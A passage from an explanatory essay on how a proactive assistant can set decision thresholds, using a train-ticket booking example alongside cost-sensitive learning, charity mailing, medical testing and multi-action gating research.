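Karlin and Rubin (1956) studied such evidence, which includes normal, binomial and Poisson observations, in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*. They showed that when the payoffs are suitably ordered, for any decision rule there is one of the form "take one action below x₀ and the other above it" that does at least as well in every state.

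For an assistant with a prior, a short argument gives the same result. Let θ₀ be the highest state in which d is not positive, and assume that every count is possible in that state. Given a count x, the expected advantage of acting has the same sign as

Σ P(θ) · d(θ) · P(x | θ)/P(x | θ₀),

because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. In states above θ₀, d is positive and the ratio never falls as x rises. In states below θ₀, d is negative or zero and the ratio never rises, so those terms can only move up towards zero. No term falls as x rises, so the sum can change sign only once, from negative to positive. The assistant should act above some cutoff on x, whatever its prior.

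The position of the cutoff depends on the prior. For a principal who shares a car and sometimes can't get it, the three states have prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. For a principal who owns a car, they are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01.

| Days she opens the timetable | Shares a car: P(G) | Shares a car: value of booking | Owns a car: P(G) | Owns a car: value of booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | −36.4 | 0.23 | −30.5 |
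| 1 | 0.38 | −22.7 | 0.64 | −13.1 |
| 2 | 0.84 | +2.0 | 0.92 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +14.3 | 0.99 | +3.2 |

The assistant should book after two days for the woman who shares a car and after three for the woman who owns one. No single threshold on P(G) works for both women, because it would have to allow a booking at 0.84 and prevent one at 0.92. Each woman does have a threshold that matches her own rule, because both rules are cutoffs on the count and P(G) rises with the count. For the woman who shares a car, a threshold of 0.80 makes no mistakes. If she then buys a car, the same threshold may lead to bookings that leave her worse off, even though a ticket is worth the same to her in each state as before.

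Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, found the same dependence for the Bayes factor, which is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Fowlie extends Karlin and Rubin's theorem to Bayes factors that rise with the observed statistic under any prior, but notes that the factor for a particular observation still depends on the prior. In the ticket example, two days of looking at the timetable multiply the odds of G by 12.6 for the woman who shares a car and by 10.8 for the woman who owns one.

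*Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (Athey, 2002) extends the result by giving conditions on payoffs and probability distributions that are necessary and sufficient for predictions of this kind. *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents* (2020) proves that the best of several ordered actions rises with the observation for any prior belief. Its proof requires each action's advantage over the one below it to increase with the state, which is a stronger assumption than single crossing because single crossing restricts only the sign of that advantage.

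A cutoff can fail if the evidence lacks a monotone likelihood ratio. Someone who looks up a train twice probably wants a ticket, but someone who looks up forty trains may be writing an article about the railway. The assistant should then book a ticket if the number of lookups is middling and do nothing if it is low or high.

Single crossing can also fail when the assistant averages over something else it can't see. Quah and Strulovici point out that two functions can each have the property while their average does not. Suppose there is an even chance of a rail strike, and the principal's need to be at the meeting is either mild or strong. If the trains run, booking has an advantage of +4 when the need is mild and +6 when it is strong. If they don't, the advantage is −2 when the need is mild and −10 when it is strong, because she would have relied on the ticket instead of arranging a lift.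 In each case, the sign of d is the same for both levels of need, so single crossing holds. Averaged over the strike, the advantage is +1 for a mild need and −2 for a strong one, so the assistant should book when she probably doesn't much need to be there and hold off when she probably does. Quah and Strulovici give the extra condition that rules this out. In this example, it would require the ratio of the loss in a strike to the gain without one not to grow with her need, but the ratio grows from 0.5 to about 1.7.

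## What goes wrong when the costs depend on the state?

In most real jobs, some unwanted actions do more harm than others, so the condition for a fixed threshold to be exactly right usually fails. If the assistant can see how the harm varies, it needs a different threshold for each situation. If it can't, the probability of the goal isn't enough to decide whether to act.

### Costs the assistant can see

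Let x stand for whatever the assistant observes about the stakes. If x settles both the benefit of a wanted action and the harm of an unwanted one, the assistant should act when

P(G | E) > c(x)/(b(x) + c(x)).

Concentration and screen size, two of the factors that move Horvitz's threshold, change c, and the user's hurry changes b. If b and c both start at 10, concentration that raises c to 40 raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, and a hurry that raises b to 30 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25. Horvitz also suggests letting the payoffs depend on time and on the length of the message the user is reading, which would make the timing of the offer part of the same calculation.

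Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on card fraud, tests such a threshold on real data, with payoffs close to those in Elkan's card example. The operator again earns 2% of each legitimate payment, but it loses the amount plus €20 when it accepts a fraudulent one, and €10 when it refuses a legitimate one. For a payment of x euros, it should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

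(10 + 0.02x)/(30 + 1.02x).

That is 0.25 for a €10 payment, 0.09 for €100 and 0.03 for €1,000.

Recomputing the threshold for every payment added surprisingly little. On a test set of about 142,000 payments, a fixed threshold of 0.19, the average of the individual thresholds, earned €236,756, and individual thresholds earned €237,032. After Probabl recalibrated the classifier, they earned €238,328 and €238,588. Recalibration added about six times as much as recomputing the threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.03, tuned for profit on the training data, earned €238,123 even without recalibration. That threshold is about right for €1,000 payments, where a missed fraud is expensive, and its errors on small payments cost little.

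These gaps are too small to rank the methods. The test set contained only 246 frauds, and missing an average one cost about €140, so recomputing saved less than the cost of missing two average frauds. The classifier also gave most payments a very low probability of fraud, so they pass under any of these thresholds.

An assistant can't observe its user's concentration directly, the way the operator can read the amount of a payment. If she hasn't touched the keyboard for five minutes, she may be thinking hard or out at lunch. A pop-up would be a nuisance in the first case and harmless in the second. Her concentration is therefore part of the hidden state, and x is only evidence about it.

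### The same probability, opposite decisions

The train ticket example shows how hidden costs affect a threshold. A wanted booking is still worth +10 and an ordinary mistake still costs 40, but a severe mistake is now also possible. In that case, the principal has no use for the ticket, and the fare takes money she was keeping for the rent. The rent payment then fails, which costs her 500.

The severe mistake can't happen early in the month, because the rent has already gone out, but late in the month it has a 2% probability. The evidence that she wants to travel is equally strong both times.

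| State | Advantage of booking | Early in the month | Late in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the ticket | +10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary mistake | −40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Severe mistake | −500 | 0 | 0.02 |
| **Expected value of booking** | | **+5** | **−4.2** |

The assistant should book early in the month and leave the ticket alone late in the month, but P(G) is 0.90 both times. Any rule that takes only P(G) as its input, whether or not it uses a threshold, has to treat the two occasions alike. If they are equally common, booking on both earns an average of 0.4, booking on neither earns 0, and booking only early in the month earns 2.5. Better calibration would not help, because 0.90 is the correct probability both times.

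With P(G) at 0.90, booking stops being worthwhile once the probability of the severe mistake exceeds 1 in 92. A designer could protect the principal by raising the threshold to 500/510, or 0.98, which would be right if every mistake were severe. The assistant would then never make a booking with a negative expected value, but it would also refuse the early booking, which has a positive one. Keeping the threshold at 0.80 allows both bookings, and the late one could lose any amount, because P(G) doesn't limit the size of the severe harm.

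Hidden stakes can also make a low threshold necessary. Suppose the assistant gives G a probability of only 0.30, and no mistake would be severe. Half of that 0.30 is the ordinary case, where a ticket is worth 10. The other half is an urgent case: the last seats are about to sell out, and missing the meeting would cost the principal a job. Booking is worth 400 there. Its expected value is

0.15 × 400 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.70 × (−40) = 60 + 1.5 − 28 = +33.5.

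The assistant should buy the ticket even though the user probably doesn't want it. Without the urgent case, the same 0.30 probability that the user wants the ticket would give an expected value of 3 − 28 = −25. An urgent case with a probability of about 6.4% is enough to raise the expected value to zero.

Under the expected-value rule, the assistant books at a confidence of 0.30 in this case but does not book at 0.90 late in the month. No single threshold gives both decisions, because it would have to be below 0.30 to allow the first booking and at least 0.90 to prevent the second.

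### Weighting probabilities by the stakes

A threshold can still give the right decision if it applies to a different quantity. Multiply the probability of each state by the size of its stake, |d(s)|, ignoring the sign. Then divide by the total, so that the results add up to one:

w(s) = P(s | E) · |d(s)| / Σ P(s′ | E) · |d(s′)|,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the states. The assistant should act if the favourable states, those where d is positive, hold more than half of the total weight.

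The expected advantage of acting is the sum of P · |d| over the favourable states minus the same sum over the unfavourable ones. It is positive exactly when the favourable sum is larger, which means that the favourable sum is more than half of the combined total.

| Situation | P(G) | Favourable sum | Unfavourable sum | Favourable share | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the month | 0.90 | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | +5 |
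| Late in the month | 0.90 | 9 | 13.2 | 0.41 | −4.2 |
| Possibly urgent | 0.30 | 61.5 | 28 | 0.69 | +33.5 |
| Not urgent | 0.30 | 3 | 28 | 0.10 | −25 |

Acting when the favourable share exceeds one half is the expected-value rule in another form, so the two always agree. With one benefit b and one harm c, the favourable share is pb/(pb + (1 − p)c), which exceeds one half exactly when p exceeds c/(b + c). The ordinary threshold is the special case in which all the benefits are the same size and all the harms are the same size.

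The calculation does not use the named goal. If the principal wants a ticket but a colleague has already bought her one, buying a second wastes money. That state counts against booking even though it belongs to G.

The favourable share weights each outcome's probability by its stake, so it is not itself the probability that anything is true. Late in the month, the severe mistake has a probability of 2% but holds 45% of the weight. An operator can still check the shares against a log by adding up stakes instead of counting cases. Among bookings with a share of 0.69, favourable outcomes should make up 69% of the total stake, whatever fraction of the bookings they are. The share indicates whether to book, but not how much booking is worth. It is 0.69 both early in the month and in the possibly urgent case, although booking is worth almost seven times as much in the urgent case.

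Someone has to put a number on the rare harms, which is difficult. If the failed rent payment cost 250 instead of 500, the favourable share late in the month would be 0.52, and the assistant should book. The decision therefore depends on a harm that occurs in one case out of fifty, so the assistant's log will contain few examples of it.

### Letters to donors

Charities face the same problem when they decide whom to ask for money, because they don't know who will give or how much. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) studied this problem in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, using data that a data-mining contest had released from a 1997 mailing by the Paralyzed Veterans of America. Each letter cost $0.68, and about 5% of the recipients gave. The contest supplied 95,412 records for training and 96,367 for testing.

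A companion paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, states the decision rule. If y(x) is the expected gift from a person with characteristics x, assuming that she gives at all, the charity should write to her when

P(gives | x) > 0.68/y(x).

Someone expected to give $10 if she gives should get a letter when her probability of giving is above 6.8%, but the threshold falls to 1.4% for someone expected to give $50.

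A single cutoff on the probability would do badly here, because people who are more likely to give tend to give less. *Mining Customer Value*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, points out that ranking people by probability therefore pushes the most valuable donors down the list. For example, a person with a 3% chance of giving $40 brings in $1.20 on average, while a person with an 8% chance of giving $7 brings in 56 cents, which is less than the cost of mailing the letter.

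This correlation is one reason to estimate the amount and the probability together. The other is that the training data include amounts only for people who gave, who are not typical of everyone on the mailing list. Economists call this sample selection bias, and Zadrozny and Elkan based their correction on James Heckman's work. *3.4 Prediction*, a thesis chapter on the same donation data, describes Heckman's original problem. Researchers had wages only for women who worked, so a model fitted to those wages could mispredict the wages other women would be offered. Heckman's method first models who works, then uses the result to correct the wage model.

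For the letters, the rule uses the expected gift among people who would give. A model that fitted the donors perfectly at every x would supply exactly that and need no correction. But a simple regression fits best for the kinds of people who give often, and the charity has to apply it to everyone, so its estimates may need correcting.

The companion paper gives an idea of how much the amounts matter. Writing to everyone in the test set earned $10,560. Assuming that each person had the same 5% chance of giving, and varying only the estimated gifts, earned $12,252. Using the best individual probabilities raised that to $14,741. A standard decision tree, simplified to maximize accuracy, predicted that nobody would give, so it was right about 95% of the time but earned nothing. A threshold of 0.5 on the improved probabilities would also have earned nothing, because they were all below 0.5.

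Zadrozny and Elkan's main comparison was with MetaCost, an earlier method that uses estimated costs to relabel the training examples and then trains an ordinary classifier on the new labels. Their own method applied the decision rule directly to each person. Wang and colleagues reprint the profits:

| Source of the probabilities | MetaCost | Direct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed decision tree | $12,835 | $14,321 |
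| Decision tree that ignores sparse branches | $11,283 | $14,161 |
| Recalibrated naive Bayes classifier | $14,113 | $15,094 |
| Average of the two trees | $13,284 | $14,879 |
| Average of all three | $13,515 | $15,329 |

Deciding directly earned more in every row. By Zadrozny and Elkan's analysis, a difference must be at least $1,090 to be statistically significant, and four of the five differences meet that threshold. The best result also beat the contest winner's $14,712, but not by a statistically significant amount.

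Wang and colleagues later earned $20,693 from the same test set with less than half as many letters as the winner. They object that the earlier methods estimate the probability of giving from frequencies alone and use the amount only at the end, so the rare large donors have little influence on the model. Their method uses profit from the start to choose which patterns in the data to rely on. Their objection is about estimating the probability and the amount from limited data. If both estimates were exact, multiplying them at the end would lose nothing.

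### Recent tests of example-dependent costs

In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) start from the same quantity as the stake-weighted rule, the advantage d, which is the difference between the rewards of the two possible actions on an example. The sign of d gives the correct action, and its size gives the cost of a mistake. They score a classifier by the cost of its mistakes as a fraction of the cost of getting every example wrong.

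Where nobody has recorded the costs, researchers have derived them from disagreement or from the distance to a cutoff. If ten people judge whether a comment is toxic and all ten agree, a mistake counts about seven times as much as it does when they split 6 to 4. On this task, one classifier got 5.3% of the cases wrong but incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its errors were on comments that people disagreed about. For high blood pressure, where the cost is the distance from 130 mmHg, the error rate was 21.7% and the share of the possible cost was 14.8%.

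They also tried using the costs in training. One method weights each example by |d| and then acts when the classifier's output is at least 0.5. A classifier that minimized this weighted loss exactly would output the favourable share, so in theory the method learns the right quantity. In practice, it cut the cost of mistakes by 14.5% on photographs of injured turkeys, raised it by 6.6% on photographs of plants, and made little difference on the comments and the blood pressure data. None of the other methods they tested was consistently better than ordinary training.

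Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps when the costs are predictable from the inputs. On artificial data built to have that property, weighting reduced the cost by 20%. But the noise in that data is symmetric, so an action is more likely than not to be correct exactly when its expected advantage is positive. Ordinary training would therefore already lead to the right boundary with enough data, and weighting can only help the classifier find it from limited data.

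The ticket is a harder case. Late in the month, a classifier trained to predict whether booking is the better action should output 0.90, and one trained with weights should output 0.41. Costs derived from disagreement are by construction small in doubtful cases, so these experiments are weak evidence about an assistant whose rare mistakes are also its worst.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) separates the cost of each error into an average and a deviation from it, and concludes that when a few very costly examples account for most of the total cost, the number of errors is a poor guide to that total. For the ticket assistant, severe mistakes in 2% of bookings can be enough. Out of 100 bookings late in the month, 90 would be wanted and gain 900, but eight ordinary mistakes would cost 320 and two severe ones 1,000, for a net loss of 420. Early in the month, all ten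 mistakes would be ordinary, and the same 90% success rate would yield a net gain of 500.

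## What changes when the assistant has more than two actions?

So far the assistant could only book the ticket or do nothing. Most assistants can also ask, make a suggestion or do part of the job. In the simple version of the ticket example, the principal either wants the ticket or does not, and every unwanted booking costs 40. The probability p that she wants it still describes the whole posterior, so the assistant can still decide by comparing p with fixed thresholds. But it now needs several thresholds, and each depends on which other actions are available.

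### One line for each action

Each additional action adds a straight line to Horvitz's graph, and the best action at any p is still the one whose line is highest there. These highest segments, from p = 0 to p = 1, form the upper envelope.

Two different lines cross at most once, and if they cross, each action is better than the other on only one side. The probabilities at which an action is better than all the others therefore form a single interval, if there are any. With n actions, there are at most n intervals and n − 1 cutoffs. The slopes of the lines on the envelope increase from left to right, because a line can overtake another only if it has a greater slope.

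The cutoff between two neighbours on the envelope is still c/(b + c), but b and c are now the steeper action's gain and loss relative to its neighbour instead of to doing nothing. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, gives this formula for any number of actions and an example with three. Their payoffs are 1, 0 and −2 in one state and −1, 0 and 1 in the other. Moving from the first action to the second loses 1 in one state and gains 1 in the other, so the cutoff is 1/2. Moving from the second to the third loses 2 or gains 1, so the cutoff is 2/3. Without the second action, moving from the first to the third loses 3 or gains 2, and the only cutoff is 3/5.

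### Asking before booking

As Horvitz points out, asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't have the goal, and less good than acting when she does. Suppose that asking about the ticket is worth +7 if she wants it and −2 if she does not. The question interrupts her either way, but a yes leads to a booking and a no prevents a bad one. (These payoffs assume that the assistant can rely on her answer.) The three expected values are:

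- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 7p − 2(1 − p) = 9p − 2
- booking: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

Asking has a higher expected value than doing nothing once confidence exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. Booking has a higher expected value than asking once confidence exceeds 38/41, or about 0.93. Without the option to ask, the cutoff for booking was 0.80.

The cutoff for booking rises because asking is a better alternative than doing nothing. If she wants the ticket, booking gains only 3 over asking, compared with 10 over doing nothing, and it still risks a loss of 38 relative to asking if she doesn't.

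| Posterior | Value of asking | Value of booking | Best without asking | Best with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | −0.6 | −32 | wait | wait |
| 0.72 | +4.5 | −4 | wait | ask |
| 0.90 | +6.1 | +5 | book | ask |

If a designer adds the question but keeps 0.80 as the booking threshold, the assistant will take an unnecessary risk by booking at confidence levels between 0.80 and 0.93, where asking would be better. An assistant that never asks also loses value between 0.22 and 0.80, where asking is again the best action. Its loss is greatest at 0.80, where asking is worth 5.2 and the other two actions are worth nothing.

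The old cutoff always lies between the two new ones, because the harms and benefits of moving from doing nothing to asking, and then from asking to booking, add up to those of moving straight from doing nothing to booking. Here the new cutoffs are 2/9 and 38/41, and adding their numerators and denominators gives (2 + 38)/(9 + 41) = 40/50, the old cutoff.

Each cutoff depends only on the two actions it separates. If an unwanted ticket cost 190 instead of 40, the cutoff for booking would rise from 0.93 to 0.98, but the cutoff for asking would stay at 0.22. The assistant would ask in some cases where it would previously have booked, and it would do nothing as often as before. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reports the same property in a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction makes the robot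 ask about some instructions it would otherwise have executed, but doesn't change which ones it refuses.

Chow's reject option is similar to asking. A classifier using it declines to answer when its highest probability is below 1 − c, where c is the fixed penalty for declining (*Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty*, 2025).

### When asking is never best

Assume that asking is worse than booking if she certainly wants the ticket, and worse than doing nothing if she certainly doesn't. Then asking is best somewhere if and only if its line is above the other two at the point where they cross. That point is the lowest part of the envelope relative to any line that starts and ends below it. For the ticket, the other two lines cross at 0.80 with a value of 0, so the condition is

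0.8 × (value of asking if wanted) + 0.2 × (value of asking if not wanted) > 0.

With +7 and −2, the weighted sum is 0.80 × 7 + 0.20 × (−2) = 5.2. If added annoyance lowered the value of asking by 5.2 in both states, the two cutoffs would meet at 0.80, leaving no range of probabilities in which asking is the best choice.

If the question became more annoying by 6, asking would be worth +1 or −8. The formula would then put the cutoff for asking at 0.89, above the cutoff for booking at 0.78, which is the wrong order. A program that booked above 0.78 would book at 0.79, where booking has an expected value of −0.5. The designer should drop the question and go back to booking above 0.80.

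Neither booking nor doing nothing beats that annoying question in both states, because booking is worse if she doesn't want the ticket and doing nothing is worse if she does. But a random mixture of the two does beat it. If the assistant booked 15% of the time and otherwise did nothing, it would average +1.5 when she wanted the ticket and −6 when she did not. Rosenthal proves that, in general, an action is never best at any probability if and only if some other action, or some random mixture of actions, does better in every state.

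Derner states the condition in terms of Yao's theory of three-way decisions, in which the middle option is used only if the cutoff for accepting is above the cutoff for rejecting. Derner assigns a loss of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction and 4 to refusing a clear one. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should ask whenever the probability of "clear" is between 0.40 and 0.95. Doubling the losses for asking narrows the interval to between 0.67 and 0.89, and tripling them leaves no interval at all.

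Adding an option can also mean that an old one is never the best choice. If an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, Derner's robot should never refuse it, because asking is better than refusing in both cases.

### Tests as a third action in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they can order a test before deciding on treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains how Pauker and Kassirer extended their threshold to this case. One threshold separates doing nothing from testing, and a second separates testing from treating straight away. For stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, doctors' choices in hypothetical cases implied a single treatment threshold of 79.6%. With a rapid molecular test available, the calculated thresholds were 8.2% and 97%.

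For stable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, de Rooij and colleagues list a single treatment threshold of 51.4% when no test is available, and a pair of thresholds, 2.2% and 0.7%, when one is. The 0.7% must be a misprint, because having a test available can't lower the threshold for treating without testing.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, show how much the available actions can matter. They calculated that an adult with a fever in rural Burkina Faso had a 25.1% probability of malaria in the rainy season. The best response at that probability varied:

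- If money doesn't matter, the nurse should test, because 25.1% lies between the two thresholds of 3% and 60.9%.
- If costs count and the drug is the recommended artemisinin combination at €2, the nurse should neither test nor treat. The treatment threshold is 52.5%, and the test costs €0.71 when it would be worth using only below €0.64.
- If an older drug combination at €0.14 is available, the nurse should treat without testing. The treatment threshold falls to 10.3%, and the test would be worth using only below €0.24.

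The second and third answers use the higher of the two values that Bisoffi and colleagues place on preventing a death. Both answers also assume that the drugs are equally safe and effective, so the expensive one is never the best choice once the cheap one is available. The cheap drug also makes testing less attractive, because withholding treatment from patients who don't need it saves less money.

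### Does the choice move in one direction?

In the ticket example, a higher p takes the assistant from doing nothing to asking and then to booking. Tang and colleagues give a general condition for this in their Proposition 1. They assume a single need that is either present or absent, and a list of actions that a designer has ordered in advance by interference or risk. Write uᵢ for the payoff of action i when the need is absent, and mᵢ for the slope of its line, which is its payoff when the need is present minus uᵢ. Two lines with different slopes cross at

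p = (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(mⱼ − mᵢ).

A crossing between two actions' expected-value lines, even at a probability between 0 and 1, changes the decision only if no other action has a higher expected value there. The lines for doing nothing and booking cross at 0.80, but asking has a higher expected value at that point, so the decision does not change there.

If the slopes never decrease along the designer's list, the best action can only move forward through the list as p rises. This is because a later action's advantage over an earlier one never shrinks as p rises, so once the later action is better, it stays better. The choice may skip actions that are never best. The ticket example meets the condition, with slopes of 0, 9 and 50.

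With one yes-or-no goal, a designer can always get such an order by sorting the actions by slope, but it may differ from the order the designer had in mind. Tang and colleagues distinguish asking, assisting (for example, with a suggestion or a draft) and acting, and they deny that these form a simple scale of autonomy. A question reduces uncertainty but takes effort to answer. A suggestion leaves the user in control but can steer her choice. Acting saves her effort but raises problems of permission, reversal and accountability.

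Two kinds of assistance with the ticket show how the order can change. The assistant could show train times in a side panel, which she can easily ignore. Or it could pay a fee to hold a seat and open a completed order form for her to confirm. Both count as assisting, but they fall on opposite sides of asking:

| Action | If wanted | If not wanted | Slope | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.14 |
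| Show train times | +3 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Ask | +7 | −2 | 9 | 0.27 to 0.83 |
| Hold a seat | +9 | −12 | 21 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Book | +10 | −40 | 50 | above 0.97 |

A designer who requires more confidence for every kind of assistance than for a question would hold back the side panel where it is most useful. The cutoff for booking also rises again in the table. It was 0.80 with two actions and 0.93 with three, and it is 0.97 with five, although the payoffs of booking have not changed.

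### Gates that look only at need

In many systems, a gate decides whether to intervene, and a second component then chooses what to do. The gate should open at the lowest probability where some available action has a higher expected value than doing nothing. For the ticket, that probability is 0.80 if the second component can only book, 0.22 if it can also ask, and 0.14 if it can show train times as well. The gate's designer therefore needs to know what the second component can do to set the right threshold.

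This is partly why Tang and colleagues warn about gates that apply a fixed threshold to the probability of need. At the same probability, intervening may be worthwhile with a good suggestion and harmful with a poor one or a risky action. They also note that an extra interruption cost shifts a line without changing its slope only if the cost is the same whether or not the need is present. If the annoyance of every question about the ticket rose by 1, the cutoff for asking would rise from 0.22 to 0.33, but if it rose only for unwanted questions, the cutoff would rise to 0.30.

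The available actions can change from one step of a task to the next. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides how much scrutiny each of an agent's tool calls needs. It can run the call directly, check it first, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or send it to a person for approval, among other options. The controller estimates the call's expected harm, which is the probability of failure times the harm a failure would do, scored from 0 to 1. It then picks the option with the lowest total of remaining harm and cost.

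With the standard costs, running the call directly is best up to an expected harm of about 0.035, and checking it is best just above that. If the call is reversible, running it in a sandbox becomes best at about 0.045. An irreversible call can't be sandboxed, so checking it remains best until about 0.09, when asking for human approval becomes best.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of tasks with 20 calls each, and gave the main methods the same computing budget. Ranking calls by probability of failure, and only checking the riskiest ones, led to a serious failure in 19.25% of tasks. Adding sandboxes and human approval reduced this to 14.75%, and the full controller reduced it to 7.02%. Limiting the full controller to checking raised the rate to 15.53%, so much of its advantage depended on the extra actions. A simpler rule, which ranked calls by expected harm and gave the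 worst ones the strongest available scrutiny, did slightly better at 5.82%, but it sent 12.6% of calls to a person, compared with 8.7% for the full controller. These percentages are not estimates for real agents, because they depend on assumptions about how well each kind of scrutiny works, such as that human approval prevents 96% of failures.

### Probabilities that never reach the cutoff

Adding a middle option can raise the cutoff for acting above the highest probability the assistant can report. Derner found this in a version of the robot gate that used only votes. A language model classified each instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the gate converted the votes into probabilities, leaving a little probability for categories that got no votes. For two of the six model setups, even a unanimous vote for "clear" gave a probability of only 0.86 or 0.89.

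With Derner's costs, and with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other three categories, executing is better than asking only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 0.893. Both setups therefore asked about every instruction the model had unanimously called clear. If the robot could only execute or refuse, the cutoff would have been 0.68, and both setups would have executed all of these instructions.

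This caution was defensible on household instructions, where 38 of one setup's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. On a smart-home benchmark, the two setups gave 78 and 76 such votes, all of them right, so those questions were all unnecessary. Both setups had an average loss of 0.49 per instruction on that benchmark. Derner's full gate, which also uses the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, reduced the loss to 0.13 and 0.09, respectively.

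## What changes when several goals compete?

So far the assistant has had to decide whether the principal wants one particular thing. Often, though, it can be sure that she wants one of several things without knowing which. Suppose she is visiting a client on Thursday, and the client has offices in Leeds, York and Hull. The assistant could buy a ticket to any of the three. Its posterior is now a list of probabilities rather than a single number.

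The obvious way to extend the threshold rule to several goals is to apply it to the most likely one. The assistant takes the action that suits that goal if its probability exceeds t, and otherwise does nothing. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call this approach predict-then-act and report that most earlier work on robots that share control with a person followed it. "Top-goal rule" is a more exact name, because the rule uses only the highest probability.

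### One action for each goal

Give each goal i its own action, and let the assistant take at most one of them. The action has a benefit bᵢ if i is her goal and does harm cᵢ if anything else is true, including that she wants no ticket at all. If goal i has probability pᵢ, the expected advantage of its action over doing nothing is

pᵢ · bᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) · cᵢ = (bᵢ + cᵢ) · (pᵢ − tᵢ), where tᵢ = cᵢ/(bᵢ + cᵢ).

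If b and c are the same for every goal, the expected value of acting on goal i is (b + c) · (pᵢ − t). This value is highest for the likeliest goal, and it is positive for that goal exactly when the goal's probability exceeds t. The top-goal rule therefore matches the expected-value rule. With the usual ticket payoffs of +10 and −40, buying ticket i has an expected value of 50pᵢ − 40, so the assistant should buy the likeliest ticket if its probability is above 0.80.

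"The same c" means that c must be the same for every way of being wrong. Suppose a Leeds ticket costs the principal 40 if she needs to be in Hull, but only 15 if she needs to be in York, because she can pay to extend it. At a probability of 0.70 for Leeds, the ticket is worth 7 − 4.5 = +2.5 if the other 0.30 is on York and 7 − 12 = −5 if it is on Hull. No fixed threshold can give the right answer in both cases, for the same reason that the threshold failed for a single goal when fares were hidden.

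If t is one half or higher, the rule doesn't require equal payoffs across goals. Two goals can't both have a probability above one half, so the assistant never has to choose between two actions that are both better than doing nothing. Each goal's break-even probability must still equal t, which fixes the ratio of cᵢ to bᵢ but not their sizes. For example, a first-class York ticket with payoffs of +30 and −120 breaks even at 0.80, as the Leeds ticket does, so a threshold of 0.80 is right for both.

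Below one half, the sizes matter too. Let the fares be refundable, so that a Leeds ticket is worth +10 or −5 and a first-class York ticket +40 or −20. Both break even at one third. The assistant gives Leeds a probability of 0.50, York 0.45, and 0.05 to her wanting no ticket:

- Leeds ticket: 0.50 × 10 − 0.50 × 5 = +2.5
- York ticket: 0.45 × 40 − 0.55 × 20 = +7

Both tickets are better than doing nothing, but following the top-goal rule means buying the worse one. Both b and c must be the same for every goal to rule this out for all probabilities. If two goals have the same probability p, and p is above t, their actions must have the same expected value. Otherwise, a slight shift in the probabilities could make the goal with the worse action more likely, and the rule would select that action. The expected values are (b₁ + c₁)(p − t) and (b₂ + c₂)(p − t), so b₁ + c₁ = b₂ + c₂. Both goals have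 the same threshold t, and therefore the same ratio c/b, so b₁ = b₂ and c₁ = c₂.

A cautious assistant, with a threshold of 0.80 or 0.95, therefore meets its condition more easily than an eager one. Neither condition helps if an action serves more than one goal.

### Actions that help under several goals

Suppose again that tickets are non-refundable, with values of +10 and −40, and that the assistant is certain she will travel. It assigns probabilities of 0.40 to Leeds, 0.35 to York and 0.25 to Hull. It can also buy a day pass that covers all three cities. The pass costs more than a ticket, so it is worth only +6, but it has that value wherever she goes.

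| Action | Leeds (0.40) | York (0.35) | Hull (0.25) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to Leeds | +10 | −40 | −40 | −20 |
| Ticket to York | −40 | +10 | −40 | −22.5 |
| Ticket to Hull | −40 | −40 | +10 | −27.5 |
| Day pass | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The day pass is a hedging action because it helps under several goals, though here it is the best action for none of them. No threshold leads the top-goal rule to buy it. With t below 0.40, the assistant buys the Leeds ticket and loses 20 on average. With a higher t, it does nothing and misses the pass's expected gain of 6. Even with better evidence, the pass remains better than a ticket until the probability of one city exceeds 0.92, because only then does the ticket's expected value, 50p − 40, exceed 6.

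A designer could patch the rule by making the pass the fallback. "Buy the likeliest ticket above 0.92, otherwise buy the pass" matches expected value in this example, but only because the pass is equally good for all three cities and she is certain to travel. Suppose the only pass on sale covers Leeds and York. It is worth +8 if she goes to either and −40 if she goes to Hull. Consider two posteriors with the same top probability:

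- Leeds 0.50, York 0.45, Hull 0.05: the pass is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 40 = +5.6
- Leeds 0.50, York 0.05, Hull 0.45: the pass is worth 0.55 × 8 − 0.45 × 40 = −13.6

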